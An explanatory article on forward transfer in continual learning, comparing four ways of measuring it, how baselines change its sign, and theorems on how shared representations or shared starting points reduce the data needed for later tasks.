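# Forward transfer in sequential learning: when earlier tasks help with a new one, and how far

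## What forward transfer is and how it is measured

Forward transfer is the effect that learning earlier tasks has on how well, or how quickly, a learner masters the next one. A person who speaks Spanish usually learns Italian faster than a person who speaks only Finnish. A neural network trained to tell cat breeds apart may need fewer pictures to learn to tell dog breeds apart, but it may also need more. Much of the research on forward transfer deals with cases where earlier training has no effect or does harm.

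Forward transfer is the hoped-for benefit of earlier tasks when a system learns a new one. It is studied in continual learning, also called lifelong learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system trains on tasks one after another instead of all together. Researchers there have spent most of their effort on a different problem, which is that networks tend to lose old skills as they learn new ones. Forward transfer has proved hard to find. Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Transfer in Continual Learning*, write that studies on current language-model benchmarks routinely find it missing or negative. How much weight such findings deserve depends on the measure used, because the field has several, and they can give opposite results for the same training run.

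### Basic terms

A *task sequence* is a series of tasks that a learner trains on one after another, usually without full access to the data from earlier tasks. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) used a sequence of twenty tasks built from MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. In every task the network has to name the digit, but each task scrambles the pixels in its own fixed way. Each task has 1,000 training images, and the network sees each image once. When the network reaches task 7, that task is the *target task*, the new task that earlier experience may help, and tasks 1 to 6 are its possible *source tasks*. Forward transfer is the effect of those six tasks on the network's performance on task 7.

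*Backward transfer* is the effect of learning a new task on performance at old ones, and *forgetting* is the harmful case. A plain network in that experiment, with two hidden layers of 100 units, scored 78.4% on task 1 right after training on it and 45.1% once it had been through eighteen more tasks. Over the whole sequence it lost almost 20 points per earlier task. (Backward transfer can be pleasant too: plenty of students only get good at algebra while learning calculus.)

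*Negative transfer* is forward transfer below zero, which means the learner does worse on the new task than it would have without the earlier ones. Somebody who has typed on a German keyboard for years will keep hitting Z for Y on an English one, a mistake a novice has no special reason to make. We can only guess how a person would have done without the earlier experience, because the same person can't also learn the task without it. With a network, the experimenter can make the comparison by training the same network again on the target task alone, starting from a fresh initialisation (new random weights). This second run is the *from-scratch baseline*. If it reaches 70% on task 7, and the network already trained on six tasks reaches 68%, then transfer was −2 points.

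Theorems on forward transfer also use *excess error*, which is a model's error minus the lowest error reachable in its model class. Suppose the best straight line between two groups of points puts 8% of them on the wrong side, and the learned line puts 11% there. The excess error is 3 percentage points. More data can reduce only those 3, because the other 8 come from restricting the model to a straight line.

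*Sample complexity* is the number of examples needed to reach a given error with high probability. Suppose a learner wants to estimate a coin's unknown chance of landing heads. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average can be from its expected value, 738 tosses are enough to estimate it to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. If the learner has already studied many coins from the same box, and each landed heads either 30% or 70% of the time, it only needs to find out which kind the new coin is. By the same inequality, 38 tosses are enough for that. This drop from 738 to 38 is a very clear example of forward transfer. Transfer can also cause errors. If the next coin comes from another box and is fair, the learner will settle on 30% or 70% and stay 20 points off no matter how many times it tosses the coin.

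An *upper bound* is a proven limit on how large a method's error can be. For example, after 738 tosses the estimate is off by at most 5 points, with 95% confidence. A *lower bound* is a proven minimum error for every method in a class. Suppose a task is to learn yes-or-no labels for 100 objects, each set by a fair coin flip, and the learner sees 60 of the labels. It can only guess the other 40, so its average error over all 100 is at least 20%. Memorising the 60 and guessing the rest achieves exactly 20%, so the upper and lower bounds are equal in this case. If an earlier task had used the same objects with the same labels, the lower bound would fall to zero. Any bound on transfer therefore has to assume something about how the tasks relate.

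### Four ways to put a number on it

The measure that most later papers start from is that of Lopez-Paz and Ranzato. After each task they test the network on all twenty tasks, including the ones it has yet to meet, and write the results into a table. Let R(i, j) be the test accuracy on task j after training on tasks 1 to i, let b(j) be the accuracy on task j of the network at random initialisation, and let T be the number of tasks. Then

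(a) forward transfer = the average, over i = 2, …, T, of R(i−1, i) − b(i).

This is accuracy on a task just before training on it, minus what random weights would score. Researchers call it a zero-shot measure, because the network has seen no examples of the task at that point. (Backward transfer uses the same table: it is the average, over all tasks but the last, of R(T, i) − R(i, i).)

On the scrambled digits, the plain network's forward transfer was +0.0093, under one percentage point. With ten digits to choose from, random weights score around 10%. On task 2 they scored 12.0%, and the network scored 12.6% after training on task 1, a gain of 0.6 points. On task 3, random weights scored 10.7% and the trained network 9.8%, a loss of 0.9 points. These differences are mostly noise around chance level, as expected, because the network gets no information about the next scrambling before it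 sees an example. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato say that when a learner gets only a number to tell tasks apart, one cannot expect much positive transfer on this measure.

In the same experiment, one comparison method gave every task its own small network, with five units per hidden layer, and started each new network as a copy of the last trained one. The first network, which had no earlier network to copy, reached 18.2% on its task. The second reached 26.0%, the third 35.4% and the fourteenth 57.6%. The scores did not rise at every step, and five units are few enough for luck to matter. But a fully connected network doesn't use information about which pixels are neighbours, so every scrambling is equally hard for a fresh network, and the copied weights are almost certainly what helped. Measure (a) nevertheless gives this method a forward transfer of zero, because each task's network is untrained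 until the task arrives, so its score before then is the same random-initialisation score that the measure subtracts.

A related problem arises in networks that gain new output classes as they learn. *In Two Minds about Lifelong Learning* (2026) notes that zero-shot transfer in these networks is near 0% because they have not yet formed outputs for unseen classes, so the paper probes the learned features instead.

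The obvious repair is to let the learner train on the target task and compare afterwards. Let s(i) be the accuracy on task i of the from-scratch baseline. Then

(b) forward transfer = the average, over i = 2, …, T, of R(i, i) − s(i).

This matches the everyday meaning of negative transfer most closely, and some authors use it under another name with the sign flipped. *A continually expandable foundation model for brain imaging* (Mamalakis, Jimenez-Mesa and colleagues, 2026) lists it as intransigence, s minus R(i, i) averaged over the tasks, which rises when a model fails to learn new material. Meng and colleagues also distinguish (a) from the training-time sense of the term, which they study under a fixed amount of target data. Measuring (b) requires an additional training run for every task. It also reflects only final performance, so a learner that reaches the baseline's final score of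 70% after a tenth of the usual training, and then stays there, scores zero.

Speed is what the third measure captures. Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues (2021), in *Continual World*, had a simulated robot arm learn ten manipulation tasks, such as hammering, closing a faucet and unplugging a peg, and then go through all ten again, with a million steps of practice on each. They plotted the success rate, between 0 and 1, against the steps, and took the area under that curve with the length of training scaled to 1. The area (AUC) is then just the average success rate over the whole training period. With AUC_scratch as the same quantity for the from-scratch baseline,

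(c) forward transfer = (AUC − AUC_scratch) / (1 − AUC_scratch).

The denominator is the area above the fresh learner's curve. It measures *headroom*, which is how much a learner's performance on the target task could improve on what it reaches without earlier experience. In one of their task pairs, practice at placing an object on a shelf gave a forward transfer of 0.10 to unplugging a peg, so the earlier practice recovered a tenth of the area that the fresh arm had missed.

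Dividing by headroom makes hard and easy tasks comparable to some extent. A rise in average success from 0.50 to 0.56 scores 0.12, while an equal rise from 0.90 to 0.96 scores 0.60. The score cannot exceed 1 but can fall well below −1. If a fresh learner averages 0.90 and earlier training leaves the arm unable to learn the task at all, the score is −9, and one such task could dominate an average over twenty. The formula divides by zero when AUC_scratch equals 1, so Wołczyk and colleagues kept trivially easy tasks out of their benchmark. They also concede that the score depends on the training settings, and that one might care more about final performance than about learning speed.

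For every task in the twenty-task sequence, they looked up the best single earlier task to start from, and the transfer from those choices averaged 0.46. They expect a method that keeps everything useful from its past to reach at least that much, and possibly more by combining several earlier tasks. *Benchmarking World Models for Continual Learning on Compositional Tasks* (2026) also scores speed against a fresh learner, but only on a sequence's last task, one that is built from skills in the earlier ones.

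The fourth measure changes the unit. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, trained language models of many sizes on Python code, some from scratch and some after pre-training on ordinary English text. Then they worked out how much more Python a from-scratch model of the same size would have needed to match the pre-trained one. So

(d) effective data transferred = the number of extra target examples that would have bought the from-scratch learner the same performance.

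A model with 40 million parameters had 300,000 characters of Python to train on. Pre-training helped it as much as roughly 300 million extra characters of Python would have, about a thousand times what it had.

Hernandez and colleagues found that a simple formula describes the quantity when data are scarce (by which they mean at most a tenth of the data that would bring the model to 99% of its best possible performance). With D_F for the characters of Python used in fine-tuning and N for the number of parameters, going from English to Python,

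effective data transferred ≈ 19,000 × D_F^0.18 × N^0.38.

With the figures just given, this comes to about 140 million characters, or 470 times D_F. That is half the value they read off for the single model, which seems tolerable for a fit that spans four orders of magnitude in model size. The small exponent on D_F matters more than the exact constant. Ten times as much Python raises the transferred amount by a factor of only 1.5, so its ratio to D_F falls by a factor of more than six. The transferred amount can also be negative. With more than about 100 million characters of Python, models of a million parameters did better when trained from scratch than after pre-training.

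Meng and colleagues use the same conversion at a much smaller scale. On a numerical-reasoning task, a language model scored 39.7% after training on 10 examples and 58.8% after 500, so at 10 examples it had at least 19 points left to gain. Mixing in well-chosen data from earlier tasks added 6.6 points, about a third of that gap. The model would have needed about 20 examples of the new task to reach the same score without the earlier data. The gain is therefore equivalent to doubling the labelled data, which someone paying for labels can put a price on. However, this conversion requires the whole from-scratch learning curve, whereas (b) requires only its last point.

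### When the measures disagree

Suppose a network has learned several tasks and is about to learn a new one. Before training on the new task, it scores 25%, compared with 10% for a network with random weights. After training, it scores 68%, compared with 70% for a network trained from scratch. Its average accuracy during training is 56%, compared with 50% from scratch.

| Measure | After earlier tasks | Comparison | Forward transfer |
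|---|---|---|---|
| (a) accuracy before training | 25% | 10%, random initialisation | +15 points |
| (b) accuracy after training | 68% | 70%, from scratch | −2 points |
| (c) area under the learning curve | 0.56 | 0.50, from scratch | 0.06 / 0.50 = +0.12 |

All three are correct. The experienced network starts ahead and stays ahead for much of the training, but it levels off slightly too low, and the fresh network overtakes it near the end. Measure (d) therefore depends on when training stops. If the fresh network needs only 800 of the task's 1,000 examples to reach 68%, the earlier tasks were worth −200 examples at the full budget. If training stops after 50 examples, the experienced network might match a fresh one trained on 150, which makes the earlier tasks worth +100.

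The early part of the learning curve is probably more relevant to someone with fifty labelled examples per task, and the end to someone with plenty of data. Papers often report a single number as "forward transfer" without making clear which measure it is. A claim that a method "improves forward transfer" could mean that it performs better before training on the new task, learns faster, or reaches higher final performance, and in the example above the third would be false.

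### The baseline decides the sign

Papers that use the zero-shot measure don't all subtract the same baseline, and the choice can change the result drastically. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of continual learning for large language models, gives Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's formula almost unchanged. The first term is still accuracy on task i before training on it, but the subtracted term, b(i), is the performance of a model trained only on task i. In the worked example, this changes forward transfer from 25 − 10 = +15 to 25 − 70 = −45.

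On that definition, a model scores above zero only if it does better on a task it has never trained on than a model trained for exactly that task. This could happen occasionally, if the dedicated model had very little data, but scores will ordinarily be negative, often by a lot. Chen and colleagues nonetheless interpret a positive score as a sign that the model uses earlier knowledge to adapt faster, an interpretation that fits measure (b) or (c) much better. The formula seems to combine the first half of (a) with the baseline of (b), though it is hard to tell whether this was deliberate. They later compare seven methods under one protocol but report only average performance and forgetting, so the formula can't be tested on their results.

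Other recent papers use different baselines. *Learning with Unlearning* (2026) keeps random initialisation as its baseline. *Brain-Inspired Hierarchical Modularity for General Continual Learning* (2026) subtracts the score of "an untrained or reference model", so the result can be positive or negative. *CoDe-LoRA* (2026), which presents a method for fine-tuning language models on a series of tasks, compares zero-shot accuracy with that of the untrained backbone, meaning the pre-trained model before training on any task in the sequence. This is surely the better choice for language models. A transformer with random weights scores almost nothing on most tasks, so subtracting its score would credit the task sequence with everything the model learned in pre-training.

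Some papers report forward transfer without subtracting a baseline. *Drift-Conditioned Structural Replay for Continual Cardiac Ultrasound Segmentation* (2026) and *Reliability-Aware and Anatomy-Preserving Replay for Continual Echocardiographic Segmentation* (2026), which both study networks that outline structures in heart ultrasound images, state that their figure is absolute performance on tasks still to come. Such a figure cannot be negative, even if performance on a future task has dropped. A network whose score on that task fell from 0.70 at the start to 0.60 would still have a forward transfer of 0.60.

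If the network in the worked example were a pre-trained model that had scored 30% on the new task before the sequence began, the same 25% would count as +25 points with no baseline, +15 against random weights, −5 against its own starting point, and −45 against a model trained on the task alone.

### What goes into the score

Fixing the formula and the baseline does not fully settle how to measure forward transfer, as a brain-imaging study by Mamalakis and colleagues shows. Their model compresses and reconstructs three-dimensional MRI scans. They pre-trained it on scans from UK Biobank, a large British health study, then trained it in turn on four further groups of scans: healthy ageing, neurodegenerative disease, developmental and psychiatric conditions, and brain tumours. They tried three ways of updating the model: plain sequential training; elastic weight consolidation, which penalises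 changes to weights that mattered for earlier data; and their own method, which freezes the modules that mattered most.

They scored the reconstructions by structural similarity, where 1 is a perfect match, both with and without the empty background around the brain. Forward transfer for the three methods was between −0.016 and −0.023 without the background and between +0.134 and +0.151 with it. So on this metric, a preprocessing choice changed slight harm into an apparent solid benefit.

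Mamalakis and colleagues attribute the jump to the background, which is large, easy and the same in every task. A model that has never seen a tumour scan can still reproduce the black space around the head, so it gets a high score before it has recovered anything specific to the new scans. With background included, scores on upcoming tasks ranged from 0.947 to 1.000. They compared both versions with the same independently trained reference models, whose similarity scores were between 0.810 and 0.888. Those reference scores would probably be higher if they included the background. Part of the jump could therefore also come from counting background pixels in the score on the upcoming task but not in the reference score subtracted from it.

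Those references differ from the ones in the study's own formula, too. The formula subtracts the score of a randomly initialised model, whereas the results use models trained separately on each group of scans, as in the survey by Chen and colleagues. Not all the results were negative, partly because some references were weak. In a version of the experiment with two image channels, the from-scratch references for the first two groups reached only 8.2 and 6.9 decibels of peak signal-to-noise ratio, another measure of reconstruction quality on which higher is better. The continually trained models averaged around 20 decibels on groups they had just learned. Mamalakis and colleagues warn readers not to make much of beating such references, because it is easy to do.

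Including the background also changed how the methods ranked. Measured by signal-to-noise ratio, elastic weight consolidation had the smallest zero-shot forward transfer of the three with the background removed (+1.97 decibels) and the largest with it included (+5.57). The second figure is especially misleading because the method learned the final task, tumour scans, worst of the three. Its penalty on changing weights was so strong that training on tumours changed almost nothing. The model scored 19.26 decibels on them both before and after that training, while plain sequential training reached 24.45 and the module-freezing method 22.75.

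## The view that shared structure makes later tasks cheaper

The simplest explanation of forward transfer is that related tasks share a hard part. To read handwriting, for example, a learner has to ignore how the writer slanted, stretched or shifted each character. If it works out how to undo those distortions while learning to recognise an A, it doesn't have to work that out again for a B. On this view, the model learns a *representation* (the features it computes from its input) from the earlier tasks, and each later task only needs a small predictor on top. A small predictor has few adjustable numbers, so a few examples are enough to set them.

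When structure shared between tasks makes later ones easier to learn, researchers call it learning to learn. Theorems quantify the benefit both for a learner that has all its tasks at once and for one that gets them in sequence, which is harder.

### Many tasks at once

Baxter (2011) made the idea precise in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, which first appeared in 2000. Baxter's learner faces an *environment*, a collection of possible tasks, each with a probability. For every task it has a *hypothesis space*, the set of answers it will consider. In the earlier coin example, the box is the environment, and experience shrinks the hypothesis space from every chance of heads between 0 and 1 to just 30% and 70%.

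Ordinary learning means picking one answer from a hypothesis space. Baxter's learner also has to pick the hypothesis space, from a *family* of them. For the coins, the family could contain every possible pair of chances. For a neural network, each setting of the feature weights gives one hypothesis space, which contains all the predictors that a final layer could build on those features. The family contains the spaces for all possible settings. The learner has chosen well if its space contains a good answer to most of the tasks the environment will produce.

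Suppose the learner draws n tasks from the environment and gets the same number of examples of each. For a fixed accuracy, the number of examples it needs per task is of order

a + b/n,

where "of order" means up to a constant factor. Here a is the number of examples a task would need if the learner already had the right features, and b measures how rich the collection of possible feature sets is. For a network with k features and W weights in the part that computes them, this becomes k + W/n.

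The formula comes mostly from counting parameters. A network with shared features and n separate final layers has about W + nk parameters, and examples from every task help to set the W shared ones. If a network needs about one example per parameter, then with k = 10 and W = 10,000, a single task needs about 10,010 examples. Ten tasks need 1,010 each, a hundred need 110 each, and a thousand need 20 each. The number of examples per task can't fall below 10, because each task has to fit its own final layer.

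The number of examples saved depends on how much of what must be learned is shared. If the learner already has the features, W is zero and extra tasks don't reduce the number of examples needed per task. If the final layers are fixed and only the features must be learned, that number falls in proportion to 1/n. Baxter also proved a nearly matching lower bound for networks whose units output only plus or minus one. In that setting, any learning method fails on some set of n tasks if it has fewer than order k + W/n examples per task.

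These results assume that the learner studies the tasks jointly, with all n training sets available. If task 70 shows that the features are slightly wrong, the learner can change them and refit the final layers of the other tasks from their data. A learner that has discarded the data from task 1 can't refit that task's final layer. The theorem also guarantees only average accuracy over the n tasks, so accuracy may be poor on a few of them.

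The guarantee extends to new tasks only if they come from the same environment as the earlier ones, because the earlier tasks are a sample of that environment alone. Even then, it holds only on average. If the learned features allow an average error of 5% across the environment, the best possible error with those features could still be 20% or more on up to a quarter of the tasks.

The learner must also have seen enough old tasks before its features can help with new ones, because features learned from a handful of tasks may only capture the quirks of that handful. Baxter's bound on the number of tasks is of order W. With the constants included, it comes to around half a billion tasks times a logarithmic factor for W = 10,000 and an accuracy of 0.1. Baxter had not proved that so many tasks are necessary, and suspected that they aren't. In one earlier experiment, features learned from 400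 Japanese characters were good enough to classify some 2,600 others, even though the features had several hundred thousand weights. So the bounds are useful for showing how the amount of data needed changes with n, but close to useless for predicting how much a particular network will need.

### One task after another

Balcan, Blum and Vempala (2014), in *Efficient Representations for Life-Long Learning and Autoencoding*, worked out what a learner can do in a simple task sequence when it can't go back and refit everything. They illustrate part of this with a job-placement company that wants to predict who would do well in which job. The company has d test scores for each person, but performance depends on a much smaller number k of underlying qualities, such as quantitative reasoning or time management. Each quality is a weighted combination of the scores, and the company doesn't know these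 combinations. The m jobs arrive one at a time, each with its own weighted sum of the scores. A person would do well in a job if that sum is positive and wouldn't if it is negative.

Each rule is a vector of d weights, and all m vectors are assumed to lie in the same k-dimensional subspace. The learner may keep its finished rules and features, but not the labelled data from earlier tasks. The labels contain no noise.

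The proofs also assume that the inputs are spread out evenly enough for the error of a learned rule to be proportional to the angle between its arrow and the true one. If the inputs follow a standard bell curve in every direction, the learned rule and the true rule disagree on a share of cases equal to that angle divided by 180 degrees. A rule whose arrow is 9 degrees off is therefore wrong 5% of the time.

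To get every task to an error of at most ε, the learner does the following:

1. It learns the first task from scratch, on all d inputs, to an error much smaller than ε, and stores the resulting arrow as its first feature.
2. When a new task arrives, it keeps the stored features fixed and looks for a combination of them that solves the task with error at most ε.
3. If such a combination exists, it stores the coefficients, one number per feature, and goes on to the next task.
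4. If none exists, it learns the task from scratch on all d inputs, again to the much smaller error, and adds the new arrow to its features.

Step 4 needs an error smaller than the ε required on that task because later tasks combine the stored features, and the errors combine too. Take k = 10, and suppose the first ten tasks are the ten qualities themselves. The learner gets each one slightly wrong in the same way, by mixing in a small amount δ of something irrelevant, such as shoe size. Now suppose a new job needs all ten qualities equally. Its arrow has length 1, so each quality has weight 1/√10. The matching combination of learned features contains the right mixture plus 10 × δ/√10 = √10 × δ of shoe size, and no other combination does noticeably better. The error on the new job is therefore about 3.2 times the error on each old task. To keep it below ε, the learner must reduce the error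 on each old task to about ε/√10, or about ε/√k with k features.

The errors in this example all point the same way, which is the worst case. If their directions were unrelated, they would partly cancel, and the combined error would be about δ.

Errors can also grow in a worse way when two early tasks are almost identical, with true arrows less than 6 degrees apart, for instance. The plane containing both arrows depends on the small difference between them, so a small error in either arrow can tilt the plane a long way. Balcan and colleagues give an example where both learned arrows are within 0.11 radians (about 6 degrees) of the true ones, but the learned plane is at right angles to the true plane. Step 2 prevents this because the learner stores a new arrow only if the existing features can't handle the task, so every stored arrow points well away from the earlier ones. Balcan and colleagues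 proved that under this condition the errors only add up. Their proof required the from-scratch tasks to reach an error of about ε²/k, which brought the total number of examples to order dk²/ε² + km/ε.

Cao, Liu and Vempala (2021) showed in *Provable Lifelong Learning of Representations* that ε/√k is enough. Their proof tracks the set of directions in the true k-dimensional slice that the learned features already cover accurately. This set starts as a tiny ball. Each time the learner learns a task from scratch, the new arrow lies outside the set, and adding it increases the set's volume by at least 30%. The volume can't grow forever, so the number of from-scratch tasks is at most about k times the logarithm of a logarithm of k divided by ε. After that, every further task in the slice has a good enough combination of stored features.

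The total cost follows directly, if one leaves out constants and logarithms. Learning a linear rule on d inputs to error ε takes about d/ε examples, so learning it to error ε/√k takes about d√k/ε. The learner does this for about k tasks, at a total of dk^1.5/ε. Each of the m tasks also needs about k/ε examples to fit and check a combination of the stored features. Altogether this makes

dk^1.5/ε + km/ε.

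With the looser accuracy, the learner stores somewhat more than k features. Cao and colleagues add an optional refinement step that needs no new data and replaces the stored features with at most 2k that are nearly as good.

They also proved a matching lower bound by extending the shoe-size example. The first k tasks are the basic qualities, and the later ones are random mixtures of them. The learner's single-task method may return any rule within the requested error, and it makes every error in the same irrelevant direction. A random mixture then falls outside the learned features with high probability. Learning the mixture from scratch doesn't help with later tasks, because the new rule errs in the same direction and adds nothing new. The learner has to get the first k tasks right to about ε/√k, or else learn from scratch a number of later tasks that grows exponentially with k. This is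 a fairly strong result, but it depends on a single-task method whose errors are as unhelpful as possible. Ordinary training errors may well be more scattered, and then a learner might need less accuracy on the first k tasks.

### What the sequence saves

With d = 1,000 inputs and k = 10 features, learning each task alone takes 1,000 examples per task. Learning them in sequence takes 1,000 × 10^1.5, or about 31,600, examples, plus 10 per task. These counts leave out constants, logarithms and the factor 1/ε, which multiplies every term.

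| Tasks in the sequence | Each task learned alone | Learned in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 31,700 |
| 32 | 32,000 | 31,900 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 32,600 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 41,600 |

By about the 32nd task, learning the sequence has taken less total effort than learning each task alone. As long as d is much larger than k, this break-even point is close to k^1.5 and hardly depends on d. More inputs increase the effort of finding the features, but they increase the effort of learning each task alone by the same proportion.

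The saving is very uneven. A task that the stored features can handle needs 10 examples instead of 1,000, while a task that adds a feature needs about 3,200, more than three times what it would take to learn alone. Those extra examples help only with later tasks. If the sequence stops after 20 tasks, learning each one separately would have taken fewer examples overall, but the learner usually can't know that in advance.

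The figure of 32 is only a rough estimate. Including the logarithmic factors for ε = 0.1 moves the break-even point to around the 200th task, and the unknown constants could move it in either direction. It would probably come sooner if the learner could keep all its data. For the same problem, the joint-learning count is 10,000 + 10m, which is lower than the count for learning alone from the 11th task onwards. However, that count only controls the average error across tasks, whereas the sequential bound holds for every task.

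Cao and colleagues simulated the linear case with 100 tasks, 100 inputs, five true features and 200 examples per task. The learned features moved steadily closer to the true ones over the tasks, and refinement made the model smaller and more accurate. Their test on real images is weaker evidence for transfer. A version of the method for deep networks averaged 73.8% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes that arrived ten classes at a time, against 69.8% for the next best method. But this version trains a new feature network for every batch of classes, so it never takes the shortcut in step 3, and its gain could come entirely from forgetting less.

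Some tasks have more structure than a single shared slice, and a learner can use that too. For example, there may be many kinds of job, each depending on only two or three of the ten qualities. Balcan and colleagues showed that a learner can keep a second layer of features, with one group for each kind of job. The number of examples a later task needs then depends on the number of qualities relevant to that kind of job plus the logarithm of the number of kinds.

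### Beyond linear tasks and clean labels

Noiseless linear rules are much simpler than a neural network learning from messy data. Cao and colleagues extend their bound to features with one nonlinear layer, which adds a factor of k. The extension still relies on the link between angle and error. Wang, Zhang and Vinayak (2025), in *Bridging Lifelong and Multi-Task Representation Learning via Algorithm and Complexity Measure*, point out that this link may fail for such networks, even when the inputs are well behaved. They use a different approach that allows almost any class of representations, any class of final layers, and noisy labels.

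Their learner also keeps a current representation and tests it on each new task. It freezes the representation, fits a final layer to a small sample, and checks whether the error is close to the lowest possible given the noise. If so, it moves on. Otherwise, it draws a much larger sample of the new task, adds it to a memory, and retrains the representation jointly on everything in the memory, which contains data from the first task and from the tasks on which the representation failed the test. The sequential method thus includes joint learning, supported by Baxter's bound, as one step, but it requires the learner to store some old data.

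How much shared structure helps then depends on how often the test can fail. For linear features, a geometric argument gave the answer, but it doesn't apply to a general class of networks. Wang and colleagues therefore define the *task-eluder dimension*, named after an older measure. They call a new task informative if some wrong representation allows a good final layer for every earlier task but not for the new one. The task-eluder dimension is the length of the longest possible sequence of tasks in which every task is informative.

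If this number is finite, even an adversary who picks the tasks can only make the test fail a limited number of times. Write E for the task-eluder dimension, r for the complexity of the class of representations and f for that of the final layers. Up to logarithms, the total number of examples for m tasks is

(m × f + E² × (r + E × f)) / ε².

The first part covers the small tests and would be necessary even if the learner knew the perfect representation from the start. The rest goes to finding the representation and doesn't grow with the number of tasks, so its average per task shrinks towards zero as the sequence gets longer.

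For linear features, E and f are about k and r is about dk, so the total becomes (km + dk³)/ε². With d = 1,000 and k = 10, the upfront term dk³ is a million instead of 31,600, and learning in sequence starts to save data at about the 1,011th task. Wang and colleagues say they aimed for generality rather than the sharpest bound, so this later threshold is more likely a weakness of the proof than a property of noisy tasks.

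A more serious restriction is that the learner must know in advance how noisy each task is. If a prediction based on the current representation is no better than a guess, the labels might be pure noise, in which case the representation is fine. Or they might be almost perfectly predictable from features that the representation leaves out. Wang and colleagues proved that, in a simple linear case, no test can reliably tell these two situations apart with fewer than about √d examples. The problem disappears when the labels are noise-free, because any remaining error must come from the representation.

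They tested the method on artificial data, handwritten digits and photographs. When the artificial data had 3, 5 or 8 true features and little noise, the learner updated its representation 3, 5.1 and 8 times on average over 50 tasks, almost exactly as the theory predicts. With 8 features and a lot of noise it needed only 5.3 updates, apparently because a rough representation was already good enough. For the handwritten digits, they built 50 yes-or-no tasks in which the learner had to tell one digit from five others. A small network needed 4.9 updates on average and stayed below the target error of 5%. On 50 tasks of the same kind built from CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, a network with over 11 million weights needed 8 updates at a target error of 15%.

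Fewer than ten updates for 50 tasks is an encouraging result for networks that no existing theorem covers. But every task in each image experiment used the same ten classes, so the tasks shared structure by design. The experiments also counted updates and errors, but didn't measure how much data the earlier tasks saved compared with training from scratch.

### Sharing a starting point

Tasks that don't share features may still have solutions that lie close together, so a learner does well to start each new task from the middle of the old solutions. Many methods for *meta-learning*, which trains a model to adapt quickly to new tasks, are built on this idea. Khodak, Balcan and Talwalkar (2019) proved a theorem supporting it in *Provable Guarantees for Gradient-Based Meta-Learning*.

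They measure performance on a task by *regret*, the learner's total loss while learning the task minus the total loss of the best fixed model over the same steps. A learner that finds a good model slowly has a large regret. In this respect, regret is like the area under the learning curve and unlike the number of examples needed to reach a given error.

The learner uses gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the model's weights a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. Suppose the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with no misleading dips) and never steeper than G. A standard bound for s steps of size η is then

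regret ≤ (distance from start to solution)² / (2η) + ηG²s.

Small steps make the first term large, because the learner takes a long time to cover the distance, and large steps make the second term large, because the learner keeps overshooting. With the best step size, the two terms are equal and the bound is √2 × G × distance × √s. A learner that starts with no experience may have to cross the whole region of possible solutions, whose radius is D, so its regret is of order GD√s.

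Earlier tasks can give the learner a starting point closer to the new task's solution. Khodak and colleagues let the learner start each task from the average of the earlier tasks' solutions. Its average regret per task is then the sum of a term proportional to D* × √s, where D* is the largest distance between any two of the tasks' solutions, and a term that shrinks as tasks accumulate. If the tasks have nothing in common, D* is as large as the whole region, and the learner does little worse than if it learned each task separately. They also proved that, without stronger assumptions, no method can improve on this regret by more than a small constant factor.

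A single unusual task can make the largest distance between solutions much bigger than the typical one. A follow-up paper, *Adaptive Gradient-Based Meta-Learning Methods* (Khodak, Balcan and Talwalkar, 2019), replaces the largest distance with V, the root-mean-square distance between the solutions and their average, and obtains a regret of order GV√s per task. Suppose 99 tasks have the same solution and one lies 10 units away. The largest distance is 10, but V is about 1. With G = 1 and 100 steps per task, a learner that has to cover 10 units has a regret of up to about 141, and one that starts from the average has a regret of about 14. The learner doesn't have to know V beforehand, because it adjusts its step size as it sees more tasks. The analysis also covers environments that drift. The starting point then moves with them, and V is the spread around the moving point.

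However many tasks the learner has seen, it still has to move from the average to the new task's solution, just as Baxter's learner still has to fit its final layer.

Whether a starting point or a set of features is more useful depends on how the tasks are arranged. In the job example, the arrows might point in every direction within the ten-dimensional slice. Their average is then close to zero, which is about as far from every solution as a starting point chosen without experience, even though shared features would cut the number of values to learn for each task a hundredfold. If the solutions instead cluster tightly around one point but differ from it in all 1,000 directions, a good starting point is very useful and there is no small set of features to find. The follow-up paper partly combines the two with a method that learns which weights need to change from task to task and which can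 stay almost the same.

These guarantees hold for convex losses, so they don't cover deep networks. The methods people use in practice have the same form, but for them the theorems are closer to a plausible explanation than a proof.

### What has to be true

These savings depend on the tasks sharing a structure that is small enough to be worth finding. If each of the jobs drew on 1,000 unrelated qualities, k would equal d, and by the formula for the sequence, the learner would need about 32 million examples upfront and save none afterwards. The tasks don't have to fit the structure exactly. In the analysis by Balcan and colleagues, the arrows may lie slightly outside the slice, by an angle of about ε.

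The learner also has to find the structure, which is a separate problem. Balcan and colleagues consider tasks whose rules are each a list of conditions that must all hold, built from a few shared sub-lists. Finding the smallest set of sub-lists is NP-hard in general, which means that nobody knows an efficient method and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. It becomes easy if every sub-list has a condition that appears in no other sub-list. Most of these theorems also assume that the inputs are similar across tasks, and a different family of bounds is based on how much the tasks differ.

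The tasks must also be varied enough to reveal the shared structure. If the first 30 jobs all depend on the same two qualities, the learner stores two features, and the 31st job may need as many examples as it would have without the other 30. Baxter's model draws many tasks at random, so the old tasks are probably representative of the new ones. The sequential methods don't need representative tasks, because they test their features on every new task and use extra examples to learn more features when the test fails. But the test needs clean labels or a known noise level. Without either, a learner often can't work out from its data which earlier experience to rely on.

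Finally, small errors in early tasks mustn't build up. The definition of the task-eluder dimension counts a wrong representation as consistent with the past only if its errors on all earlier tasks add up to less than ε. Wang and colleagues also tried the more natural condition that each error be less than ε. Under that condition, they proved that there is an endless sequence of informative noise-free linear tasks, so the learner might never finish learning its representation.

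Each of the sequential feature methods has some protection against this, either learning certain early tasks far better than those tasks require or retraining on stored data. Ordinary sequential training of a neural network does neither. It usually stops when performance on the current task is good enough, then lets training on the next task change the features learned on earlier tasks.

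## The view that transfer is limited by how far apart the tasks are

A spam filter that works for one group of people will probably work for a new user who gets similar email and agrees with the group about what counts as spam. If either condition fails, the filter will make more mistakes. The theorems on shared structure concern how many examples a learner needs for a new task. Another family of theorems takes a model that already does well on the source task and bounds its error on the target task using the distance between the two tasks.

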